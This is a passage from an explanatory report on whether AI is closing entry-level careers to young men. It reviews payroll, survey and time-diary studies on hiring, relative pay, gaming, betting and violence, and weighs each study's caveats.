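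The best evidence for the power of expectations comes from people who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. A German study found that their life satisfaction rose when they became "retired", though their income and daily routine barely changed. A wider European study found 23 per cent less depression once people passed the early retirement age. Money and routine can't explain these improvements, but people now had a respectable reason for not working.

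Paul and colleagues pooled studies of Jahoda's theory and found that retired people were almost as short of structure, contact, purpose, status and activity as the unemployed. Yet retired people are usually content, so lacking these things seems to hurt less when nobody holds it against you. For a young man, the nearest thing to retirement is being a student, and students scored closer to employed people on these measures than retired people did. If AI closes entry-level jobs, some young men may stay in education partly because it gives them an answer when people ask what they do.

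### Pay compared with other men

A man can also lose standing while he still has a job, if other people's pay pulls ahead of his. Wu (2022) argues in *Wage Inequality and the Rise in Labor Force Exit* that this partly explains why more American men have left the labour force. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study covered men aged 25 to 54 without a four-year degree between 1980 and 2019, when their typical earnings fell from 104 per cent of the average for all workers of those ages to 69 per cent.

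Wu divided the men by state and by five broad kinds of occupation, and measured the share of each group that stopped both working and looking for work each month. This exit rate fell by 0.12 percentage points when a group's own pay rose by 10 per cent, and rose by 0.13 points when average pay in the state rose by 10 per cent, so the two effects roughly cancelled out if everybody's pay rose together. On these estimates, the long fall in relative pay added 0.49 points to the monthly exit rate, which averaged 1.9 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the total rise in exits, while changes in the men's own pay, taken alone, explained 18 per cent.

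The men seemed to compare their pay mainly with other men's. The link was about half as strong when Wu compared their pay with women's, and it was strongest for men aged 25 to 34. It appeared among white men but not among Black or Hispanic men.

Something other than lost standing could explain the link. Nearly 30 per cent of the men who left reported a disability that limited their work. Local slumps could also have both lowered pay and led men to leave, so Wu ran a second analysis that predicted each state's pay from national trends. Its estimates were about twice as large as those from the first.

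If the pattern held under AI, a boom that made some workers much richer could lead other men to leave the labor force even if their own pay never fell. Wu found that more men left where earnings were more unequal, which is consistent with this.

### Work and marriage

Work gives men standing partly by helping them marry. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American areas where competition from imports destroyed factory jobs between 1990 and 2014. Some areas lost mainly men's jobs and others mainly women's, so the economists could see what happened when young men's earnings fell relative to young women's. Fewer people married and had children, and more young men were idle or died early.

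Binder and Bound (2019) suggest in *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men* that family life also affects work, and that fewer men without degrees may be working partly because fewer now form stable families. Wu likewise suspects that marriage is part of the link between relative pay and leaving work.

The factory closures may be a poor guide to AI, though, because they hurt young men more than young women, which may not be true of AI, judging by early figures. If women's earnings fall at least as much as men's, a man's value as a husband need not fall, even if both sexes are poorer.

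### Does worklessness hurt less when it is common?

If a jobless man suffers partly because others look down on him, he should suffer less when they are jobless too. A British study that Chan and colleagues describe found that unemployment did less harm to people's well-being when their partner, the other adults in their household or people of the same sex in their region were also out of work. Similarly, a review of 29 studies found that unemployment hurt more in countries where people believe more strongly that everyone ought to work.

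This is good news for a world in which hardly anyone has a job, but less so for the years before it. While most people still work, the first to lose their jobs face the full stigma, and those who keep theirs can also feel worse because they worry that they will be next. Widespread unemployment also doesn't ease every kind of harm, since the rise in deaths after job loss was larger where local unemployment was high.

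Marienthal is an awkward case for the idea that unemployment is easier to bear when it is shared, because almost everyone there was out of work and most people still gave up. Extreme poverty is probably the main reason. The villagers had also grown up expecting to work, and could compare their lives with how they had lived three years earlier. Sharing unemployment with the neighbours may remove some of the shame, but it still leaves people with little to do all day.

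Whom a young man compares himself with also matters. Wu suggests that information technology may have widened people's comparisons from colleagues and family to their whole city or country. A 23-year-old whose friends are all unemployed might feel fairly normal on his street, then pick up his phone and see a man his age showing off the company he built with AI.

Rivalry continued in Marienthal despite shared unemployment. Oeser reports that the political and debating clubs disappeared and that conflicts shrank to quarrels between individuals.

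## Has AI begun to close careers to young men?

In 2026, young people are more likely to have trouble getting a first job than to lose one, as the men of Marienthal did, at least in office work that AI can do. Researchers in the United States, France and Canada have all found weak hiring, with little sign of mass layoffs. They disagree about how much of the weak hiring is due to AI. In the American data, young women seem to have been hurt more than young men.

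### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

Most studies rank occupations by "exposure", or how much of the work AI could do or speed up. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study that Ratigan cited, mainly used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They took an American database of the tasks that make up each occupation and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the language model could do this by itself, ½ if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1 and two score ½, has an exposure of 0.5.

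Brynjolfsson and colleagues then divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, so a high score doesn't mean that the job is about to be automated.

Their second measure uses records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. It separates requests that hand a task over to Claude from requests for help with a task the person still does.

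### What American payrolls show

The Stanford team used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. About half of that shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment at this age fell by only 2 per cent. Still, employment among workers aged 35 to 40 rose by 11 per cent over the same period,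 and the shortfall among the young has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Young workers who already had such jobs left or lost them less often than before. In jobs where workers mostly hand tasks over to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell, and this link weakened steadily with age. Employment did not fall similarly in jobs where people mostly use AI as a helper.

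Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing book learning than knowledge gained on the job. A 23-year-old accountant has mostly book learning, while a 45-year-old has plenty of both.

### Could something else explain the gap?

American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology firms were cutting back around that time after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Remote work may also make firms less keen to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near colleagues. The Stanford team tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that each one would affect similarly. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

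| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How much of the work people can do from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) |

Interest rates do not explain the gap well. The jobs they affect most, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Excluding computer occupations also hardly changed the result.

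Earlier over-hiring explains part of the fall. During the pandemic boom, exposed occupations' employment of young people rose relative to the least exposed occupations, and by mid-2020 it was 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points undid the boom, and the rest left relative employment about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for it roughly halves the gap, perhaps because the pandemic damaged graduates' schooling or because demand for graduates has weakened for other reasons. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove some of AI's own effect. The most and least exposed jobs differ so much in education that the two effects can't be separated with this data.

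A more basic problem is that the gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's large annual survey, where it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, small enough to be chance. In ADP's payroll sample, which leans towards large firms, it was 13.2 points over a similar period. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19 per cent figure is therefore not a safe estimate for all young Americans, although the fall in white-collar hiring looks real.

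Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, have pointed out that the choice of exposure measure can matter too. The Stanford team tried five other measures, and on each of them employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10 to 13 per cent.

### France and Canada

France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 per cent drop in junior hiring for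 office occupations and noted that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. That overlap makes it hard to separate the effects of AI and remote work in France, as in the United States.

Canadian researchers are more sceptical. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a study for the national statistics agency, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI, though more slowly for people under 30 and for people without a bachelor's degree. In November 2026 the agency found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The news site Head Topics reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

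Economists at the Bank of Canada reached a less comforting result. They found that unemployed people from occupations exposed to AI have had growing trouble finding work, though workers in those occupations lose jobs no more often than others do. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 points in 2025. The economists cautioned that this does not show that AI alone was responsible.

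Both Canadian findings can be true if a general slump in hiring has hit jobs exposed to AI somewhat harder than others. Hiring has certainly slumped. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds had passed 20 per cent by mid-2026, and that weak hiring accounted for more than 89 per cent of the recent rise in youth unemployment. Few teenagers work as programmers or accountants, so AI's effect on office work can't be the main reason for their high unemployment.

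### Counting jobs that never existed

To count jobs that firms never created, economists have to compare employment with what they think it would otherwise have been. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job markets, and the group RAISE US did this for American white-collar work by extending the 2005–19 growth trend to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two groups found about 31.9 million jobs, rather than the 33.4 million they expected. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

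The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the estimate of 1.5 million "missing" jobs depends on the trend chosen. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the economist Gad Levanon, uses the faster growth of 2015–19 and gets about 3 million, though it also seems to count a somewhat wider set of industries. The report itself cautions that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

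They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the wider economy. That is a modest drop, but a job advertised as entry-level may not be open to beginners. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion job postings and concluded that entry-level roles in occupations exposed to AI increasingly demand skills that entry-level workers don't have.

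### Young men and young women

Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. The table shows the share of each sex that worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022, from the payroll sample and from two national surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used as a check.

| Source | Men 22–25 | Women 22–25 | Men 35–40 | Women 35–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll sample | 51% | 66% | 65% | 74% |
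| Current Population Survey (monthly) | 31% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| American Community Survey (annual) | 34% | 41% | 48% | 52% |

The national surveys are the better guide to the whole country. In both, about two-thirds of employed men aged 22 to 25 worked outside the exposed groups, in jobs such as driving lorries, repairing machines and moving stock. The ratings cover only language models, so they are little help in predicting what robots or driverless vehicles might do to those jobs.

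Women's greater exposure helps explain why young women's employment has fallen more steeply than young men's in the payroll data. In the most exposed fifth, customer service is among the largest occupations for both sexes, but men are otherwise concentrated in software development and computer systems management, and women in accounting and human resources. The young men whom AI shuts out are a minority, but they may therefore include many who trained for well-paid, prestigious technical careers and expected the most from work.

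Prospects for men without degrees may even have improved relative to those of graduates. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) discusses a Burning Glass finding that the unemployment gap between American workers with and without degrees has shrunk, in what may be the best job market in years for those without. But in the Stanford data, people up to the age of 30 in occupations that employ few graduates also did worse where exposure to AI was high, so a few years' experience seems to protect them less than it protects graduates. These occupations include office clerks and receptionists, most of whom are women.

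### Getting stuck after getting in

A man's career can also stall after he is hired. CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall* reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and New York University that followed 1.3 million mid-career professionals over 25 years. The study found that 24.2 per cent were "stalled", which the researchers defined as going at least five years without a promotion or a meaningful raise. Most of those 25 years came before ChatGPT, so the figure better describes normal white-collar careers than the effects of AI. Millions of men were already stuck in their careers, and this posed no obvious threat to governments.

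AI might make stalled careers more common if people stop changing jobs. In the Stanford data, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022. Fewer departures mean fewer vacancies higher up, so a junior analyst may wait longer to become a manager. But many older workers are about to retire. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, projects that the American labour force will shrink by 5.9 million by 2032, largely because of ageing. It expects the worst shortages in jobs where AI helps least, which would help an apprentice electrician more than a stalled analyst.

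### When the job survives but the achievement impresses less

Pay is one rough test of whether AI is devaluing the work of people who still have jobs. Catalini and colleagues predicted that pay for measurable work would fall towards the cost of computing. Base salaries in the Stanford data had not done so by June 2026, and showed little difference between young workers who were more and less exposed to AI. Starting pay had no clear link to exposure either. However, the data leave out bonuses and shares, and employers are often slow to cut salaries.

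Pay may also not reflect changes in how much colleagues admire an achievement. Theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do, is an early example. Researchers in the field build careers on papers accepted by a few conferences, of which STOC is one of the most prestigious. The programme committee for its 2027 meeting argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions each, publishes submissions with the authors' names and asks for a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI. The public list for 2027 had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings.

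The committee can no longer treat a good paper as proof that its author has a good mind, so it wants to see the author explain it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that some of the field's professors have also urged hiring committees to consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

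The advice protects people who understand their work from people who only produce a lot of it. It also favours those who started earlier. A candidate with fifteen papers from before July 2026 can put all of them forward, but a student who begins now can put forward only three, however many good ones he writes. He has to earn the rest of his standing in the interview, where confidence and charm may count for more than on paper.

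## Where do young men's hours go when they work less?

Young men who work less spend most of the extra hours at home, looking at a screen. A growing share of that time goes to video games. Better games may have slightly reduced the hours young men work, although weak demand for their work has probably mattered more. Games also give players some of what a job provides, including a kind of rank, but few people outside the game recognise that rank. Some psychologists think that screens keep frustrated young men peaceful. Young men do seem less likely to hurt anyone on an evening when they are absorbed in a film or game, but there is hardly any evidence that the effect lasts.

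### A day without work

In *Men Without Work* (2016), the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt describes American men aged 25 to 54 who neither have a job nor are looking for one. He says they help around the house less than unemployed men who are looking for work, and volunteer less than men with jobs. He has since put their screen time at about 2,000 hours a year, roughly the hours of a full-time job. In 2024, 3.8 million men aged 25 to 40 were outside the labour force, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Out of Work and On the Dole*.

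Most of what researchers know about how young men who work less spend their days comes from time diaries. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers phone one person per household and ask what they did the day before, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. Those without jobs had 6.7 hours of leisure a day, and those with jobs had 4.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). People without jobs spent 3.6 hours of their leisure watching television and 46 minutes on games and leisure computing. But many of them are retired, so these averages are a poor guide to men in their twenties.

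*How NEETs spend their time* (O'Rourke, 2026) used the same survey to study Americans aged 16 to 24 who were not in education, employment or training between 2021 and 2024. The men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and the women 5.5. Most of the gap came from games, which the men played for about two hours more. The women spent 3.5 hours a day on housework, errands and caring, compared with 1.9 for the men. In 2003–06, the equivalent young men already had 7.0 hours of leisure a day, before most of today's games existed.

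The men also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, compared with 5.6 hours for other men their age and 4.6 for the women without work or study. The survey records who else was in the room, so it counts a man who plays online with friends all evening as alone and may overstate how isolated some of these men are.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Are "Disconnected" Young Adults Spending Their Time?* (2026) gives a more flattering picture. It found that 18- to 24-year-olds without work or study had leisure patterns similar to those of others their age, and spent more time caring for relatives and looking for work. It did not separate men from women, and many of the women are looking after children. That cannot fully explain why its findings differ from O'Rourke's, because O'Rourke found a large gap in leisure even with both sexes combined. The St. Louis analysis also discusses how likely people are to do an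 activity, which can hide differences in hours, since 95 per cent of Americans have some leisure on any given day.

Few young men could live like this without help. In an early version of a study of gaming and work, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2018) found that 67 per cent of jobless men aged 21 to 30 lived with a parent or close relative in 2015, up from 46 per cent in 2000.

### Could better games make men work less?

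Young men might play more video games because they have less work, or they might work less because games have improved. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021). They compared American time diaries from 2004–07 with those from 2014–17, leaving out full-time students under 25. Between the two periods, paid work among men aged 21 to 30 fell by 1.8 hours a week, and their leisure rose by 2.3 hours.

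An Engel curve shows how a family's spending on something changes as its income rises. Richer families spend a smaller share of their money on potatoes and a larger share on foreign holidays, so economists call holidays a luxury. Aguiar and colleagues drew the same kind of curve with free time in place of income. A "leisure luxury" is an activity that takes up a growing share of a person's free time as that free time increases.

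To draw the curves, they needed people whose free time had changed for reasons unrelated to games. The 2007–09 recession helped, because it destroyed more jobs in some states and industries than in others. They grouped young men by education, industry and region, and compared how groups with more free time and groups with less spent it.

| Activity of men aged 21–30 | Extra time on it when total leisure rises 1% | Hours a week, 2004–07 | Hours a week, 2014–17 |
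|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure computing, including games | 2.5% | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Television and films | 1.2% | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| Other leisure, such as reading and sport | 1.0% | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Sleeping, eating and personal care beyond 7 hours a day | 0.8% | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| Socialising | 0.5% | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Computing was by far the strongest luxury for young men. It was a much milder one for older men and for women, with figures between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. Some of the growth in young men's computing would therefore have happened even if games had never improved, simply because they had more free time. Aguiar and colleagues worked out how much in four steps:

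1. They took sleeping, eating and personal care as a yardstick, on the assumption that nobody had invented a better way to sleep. Young men's time on these grew by 6.7 per cent. Computing responds 3.3 times as strongly to extra leisure, so it should have grown by about 22 per cent.
2. It actually grew by 60 per cent. They credited the remaining 38 points to better computers and games. (These percentages are logarithmic. In ordinary arithmetic, the time spent computing rose by more than 80 per cent.)
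3. They converted this improvement into the value of an hour of free time. Computing made up 7.8 per cent of young men's leisure, and a 1 per cent fall in the value of free time goes with about 1.19 per cent more of it. The value of an hour therefore rose by 38.3 × 0.078 ÷ 1.19, or 2.5 per cent. This affects a man's willingness to work as much as a 2.5 per cent pay cut would.
4. Earlier research suggests that a 1 per cent pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86 per cent, counting both people who work less and people who stop working. Multiplying 2.5 by 0.86 gives a fall of 2.2 per cent.

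For a man working 38 hours a week, a 2.2 per cent fall is about 50 minutes. Young men's hours fell by 4.5 per cent over the period, so better games and computers would account for nearly half of the fall. Older men's hours fell by 1.5 per cent, so they would also explain nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two groups' declines.

These shares are less exact than they look. The effect ranges from 1.5 to 5.2 per cent depending on the values chosen for two of the model's less certain parameters. With those values fixed, sampling error still gives a range of about 0.4 to 4 per cent.

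The estimate has also changed between versions. In a working paper with the same title, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) predicted a fall in hours of 1.5 to 3.0 per cent, or 38 to 79 per cent of the gap with older men. The 2018 revision gives almost the same range and explains its two ends. The low figure assumes that young men live entirely on their wages, so working less means buying less. The high figure assumes that an extra dollar is equally valuable to them however much they work, as it might be for a man whose parents pay the rent. The published paper uses only the second assumption, and its estimate of 2.2 per cent is lower than the earlier high figure of about 3 per cent. It gives no estimate for men who have to support themselves.

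### Why many economists doubt it

The economist Gray Kimbrough thinks that video games mostly replaced television. In *Xboxes and Ex-workers?* (2019), he found that men in their twenties averaged 4.0 hours of games a week in 2015–17, up from 2.3 hours in 2003–05, but that their total time on games, television and films fell. On a given day, fewer than one in five played.

The extra gaming was also concentrated among men who lived with their parents. In 2004–06, they played about two hours a week, the same as other young men. By 2015–17, they played more than six hours, and the others fewer than three. Kimbrough argues that if better technology were the reason, gaming should have grown among young men in general. Kimbrough suggests instead that it became more acceptable for men without jobs to keep gaming into their twenties. Consistent with this, 23-year-olds born after 1985 played about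 as much as 21-year-olds born in 1982–85, and the difference between these generations had shrunk by age 25.

A change in what people find acceptable could still draw men away from work. Aguiar and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't separate better games from a stronger taste for games, and either would make staying at home more attractive. Kimbrough's other test is more damaging. The survey takes place two to five months after an earlier interview about employment, so Kimbrough could identify men who had just left a job. They didn't spend significantly more time gaming than men who were still employed. But few men in any one survey have just left a job, so the test could miss a modest difference.

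Comparisons with other countries also count against a large effect of video games on work. Young men in Japan, South Korea and Britain play the same games as Americans. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* reports that the gap in employment between younger and older men in Britain and Japan was about the same in the mid-2010s as in 2000. The gap widened in South Korea, but it had started widening in the early 1990s. The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017* reported that between 2000 and 2016 the share of young men with jobs fell by about ten percentage points in America and rose slightly in Japan.

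The timing also fits the theory poorly. The Manhattan Institute cites figures from the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that American men aged 21 to 30 worked an average of 33 hours a week in January 2004, 29 in January 2010 and 33 again in May 2017. The job market improved after 2010, and games did not get worse. Aguiar and colleagues, who measured annual hours and left out young students, found only a partial recovery by 2018. By their own method, games account for just a tenth of the fall in hours during the recession.

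*Explaining the Decline in the U.S. Employment-to-Population Ratio* (Abraham and Kearney, 2018) reviews possible reasons why fewer Americans work. It lists better leisure technology among the possible causes for which the evidence did not yet allow clear conclusions.

Popular accounts have also exaggerated how much jobless men play video games. Marginal Revolution's *Labor Force Participation and Video Games* (2016) quoted an early estimate by Erik Hurst, one of Aguiar's co-authors, that less skilled young men without jobs played for about two hours a day, and that one in ten played for six. By the team's 2018 figures, jobless men aged 21 to 30, at all levels of education, played for 5.9 hours a week, or less than an hour a day. Their total leisure had fallen since 2004–07, while their time spent on education and job search had risen. The recession may explain this, since many men who were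 used to working lost their jobs.

Americans of all ages spent an average of 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computing in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could make games better still, but estimates from Aguiar's model suggest that its effect on pay would change young men's working hours more. If AI cut a young man's pay by 10 per cent and the rest of his finances stayed the same, he would work about 8.6 per cent less, roughly four times the estimated effect of a decade of better games. A man whom nobody will hire cannot choose how much to work, but games affect how bearable the wait for a job is and perhaps how long he keeps applying.

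Games might still turn a temporary loss of work into a lasting one. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that a man who loses his job in a slump may become good at a game, or develop a habit of playing, and find work less attractive when jobs return. They could not test this because the diaries they used cover one day per person.

### Does a high rank in a game count as status?

In the United States, 97 per cent of teenage boys play video games, according to The Star's *How video games are shaping a generation of boys* (2025). Boys spend about ten hours a week on them and girls about two. Zhiying Yue, a researcher quoted in the article, says that games give young people a chance to master something, make their own choices and be with friends.

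That list overlaps with the five things Marie Jahoda thought people got from a job. The game designer Jane McGonigal, quoted in MCV's *Economic study links video games to US labour decline*, describes players who wake up with a skill to improve and teammates who are counting on them. A man in a serious team has four of Jahoda's five: a timetable, regular company, a shared goal and something to do. Whether a game also provides the fifth, status, depends on who is watching.

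Other players seem to take their rank seriously, although nobody's wages or marriage depends on it. For *Insights into Sexism* (2015), Kasumovic and Kuznekoff played the shooting game Halo 3 with strangers, using recordings of a man's or a woman's voice. Less skilled male players were more hostile to a teammate with a woman's voice and more deferential to one with a man's voice. The researchers suggested that men near the bottom of a ranking felt threatened when a woman joined the contest.

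Groups of players also develop ranks much like those at work. In World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, large teams have to cooperate to defeat the hardest enemies, and players form clubs called guilds. Williams, Ducheneaut and colleagues (2006), in *From Tree House to Barracks*, interviewed members and found that guilds ranged from loose circles of friends to strict organisations with almost military discipline. Officers in the strict guilds recruit people, settle arguments and decide who gets the rewards, which is much of what a junior manager does.

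But in *Alone Together?*, Ducheneaut, Yee and colleagues (2006) studied play records from the same game and found that people spent much of their time playing alone. Other players served as an audience and background company, so a man could show off a rare sword to strangers without joining a team.

The limit that Hirsch described also applies to games. League of Legends, one of the most popular competitive games, has a fixed number of places in its top tier on each regional server, so competition for them grows as more people play. As in football, only a few people can earn a living playing professionally. But companies can keep launching new games with new rankings, and a player who is mediocre at one may do well at another.

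AI may do less harm to these rankings than to careers. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, but millions of people still follow human champions. Cheating is the bigger danger, because an online rank means little if opponents suspect that a program earned it.

The main weakness of a rank in a game is that few people care about it. A 24-year-old in the top 1 per cent of players may have the respect of everyone he talks to in the evening but none from his father, his old classmates or the women he would like to date. The game may be a good substitute for a career if he needs only his friends' respect, but probably not if he wants to marry, unless more people come to admire skill at games. These studies looked at players in general, most of whom presumably had a job or were in school, so they cannot show whether a rank in a game makes up for never having had a career.

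### Betting and trading as contests

Sports betting and share trading offer young men contests that outsiders can understand. A man can post a screenshot of a $5,000 win, and people who don't bet or trade will know what it means. Both also seem to reward knowledge and nerve, which makes a win feel like an achievement.

But the typical player loses money. In a standard American sports bet, a man risks $110 to win $100, so he has to win more than 52.4 per cent of his bets to make a profit. If two friends back opposite teams, the bookmaker takes $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10. A fantasy league or card game between friends also produces a winner, but no bookmaker takes a share.

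Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, found that credit scores fell slightly and bankruptcies rose in American states that legalised sports betting after the Supreme Court allowed it in 2018. The damage was worse where people could bet online.

Trading shares differs from betting because the market as a whole usually grows, so a poor trader can still make money. But frequent trading is expensive. *Boys Will Be Boys* (Barber and Odean, 2001) analysed the accounts of more than 35,000 American households in the 1990s and found that men traded 45 per cent more than women. Trading lowered men's annual returns by 2.65 percentage points and women's by 1.72, compared with leaving their portfolios unchanged. Barber and Odean attributed men's heavier trading to overconfidence, which young male drivers also showed in the research that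 Wilson and Daly cited.

Neither study measured status, so they cannot show that men bet or trade to impress anyone. They do show that betting and trading can leave a man worse off. That makes these contests a poor replacement for a career, and a young man living on a modest basic income could lose that income in an afternoon.

### Do screens keep angry young men quiet?

The evolutionary account of young male violence predicts trouble when many young men have no partner. Yet violence did not surge as more young men went without sex. The psychologists William Costello and David Buss tried to explain why in *Why isn't There More Incel Violence?* (2023), beginning with the online forums of involuntarily celibate men, or incels.

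One estimate put the worldwide death toll from incel attacks at about 59. The largest incel forum had about 20,000 active users, and estimates of the number of incels in the United States ranged from 40,000 to several hundred thousand. In the largest survey identified, of 274 incels, 80 per cent completely rejected violence. Their average admiration for Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014, was 1.83 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Another study classed 1.39 per cent of posts on incel forums as legitimising violence.

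Costello and Buss contrast the 59 deaths with the 350,000 they attribute to Boko Haram, a Nigerian Islamist group with about 15,000 members. The contrast is misleading because Boko Haram is an army fighting a war, and the 350,000 comes from a United Nations estimate that consists mostly of deaths from hunger and disease caused by the conflict. A comparison with ordinary young men would be more useful, but the toll of 59 counts only attacks linked to incel ideas, so it would leave out a forum member who stabbed someone in a pub fight. The evidence shows that incel terrorism is rare, but it can't establish that incels are less violent than other men their age.

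The paper does compare incels with other men on one point. About 14 per cent of incels in one survey reported some willingness to commit rape if they could get away with it, compared with 19 to 35 per cent of men in four other studies. These studies surveyed different kinds of men at different times, the earliest in 1981, and all relied on the men answering honestly.

Costello and Buss propose the "male sedation hypothesis" to explain the lack of violence. Pornography, they suggest, may give a man's mind false signals that he is succeeding with women, which would weaken his urge to compete in real life. They cite psychologist Diana Fleischman's earlier suggestion that video games may weaken the desire for status in the same way. For example, a man who has just won several matches may feel less need to prove himself in a fight.

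Costello and Buss call the idea speculative and say it needs testing, but nobody seems to have tested it directly since. Costello and Acerbi, writing in 2026 about why incels attract so much attention, repeat the hypothesis and add online forums to the possible outlets, but still say only that it "may" explain why incels are less violent than expected. They put the death toll at about 50, citing the same 2020 article that Costello and Buss cited for a death toll of 59.

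Incel forums would be an odd outlet for status-seeking, since members gain little by succeeding. Costello and Buss report that members discourage one another from looking for a partner, resent those who find one and may even ban them. A man therefore keeps his place on a forum by staying single, which may make him less likely to compete with other men but also takes away his reasons to improve his life.

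### What films and games do to crime

A simpler explanation for the calming effect is that men who are at a screen are not out on the street. Economists call this an incapacitation effect, by analogy with prison, which prevents some crimes just by keeping people locked up. The best evidence for it comes from studies of cinema-going.

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared the audiences for violent films in the United States between 1995 and 2004 with the number of assaults on the same days. For every extra million people who watched a violent film on a given day, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between 6 p.m. and midnight, even though laboratory experiments had found that violent films make people more aggressive. Violent films attract violent men, and kept them in the cinema for a couple of hours when they might otherwise have committed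 assaults.

The drop was even larger between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended. Dahl and DellaVigna attributed this to men drinking less alcohol when they spent the evening at the cinema. They estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no sign that the crimes were postponed to the next three weeks, but their method could not measure effects over years.

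Kimbrough summarises the result of *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2016) as no evidence that video games increase violence among young men. That is reassuring about the content of games, but it is weaker than the claim that games reduce violence.

Incapacitation and sedation would have different consequences for a society with many idle young men. Incapacitation should last only while a man is playing, and perhaps for the rest of the night if he stays sober, so its effect depends on how many hours he plays. Sedation is supposed to change what he wants, so he should be less inclined to fight even on days when he can't play. Dahl and DellaVigna's evidence supports incapacitation but has little bearing on sedation. A good test of sedation would need an event that gave some young men much better access to games or pornography than similar men elsewhere,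 followed by several years of crime records.

Jobless men can become passive without screens, as the men of Marienthal did decades before video games existed. If losing work tends to make men withdraw, games may be how withdrawn men now pass the time, and taking the games away would not necessarily lead them to fight.

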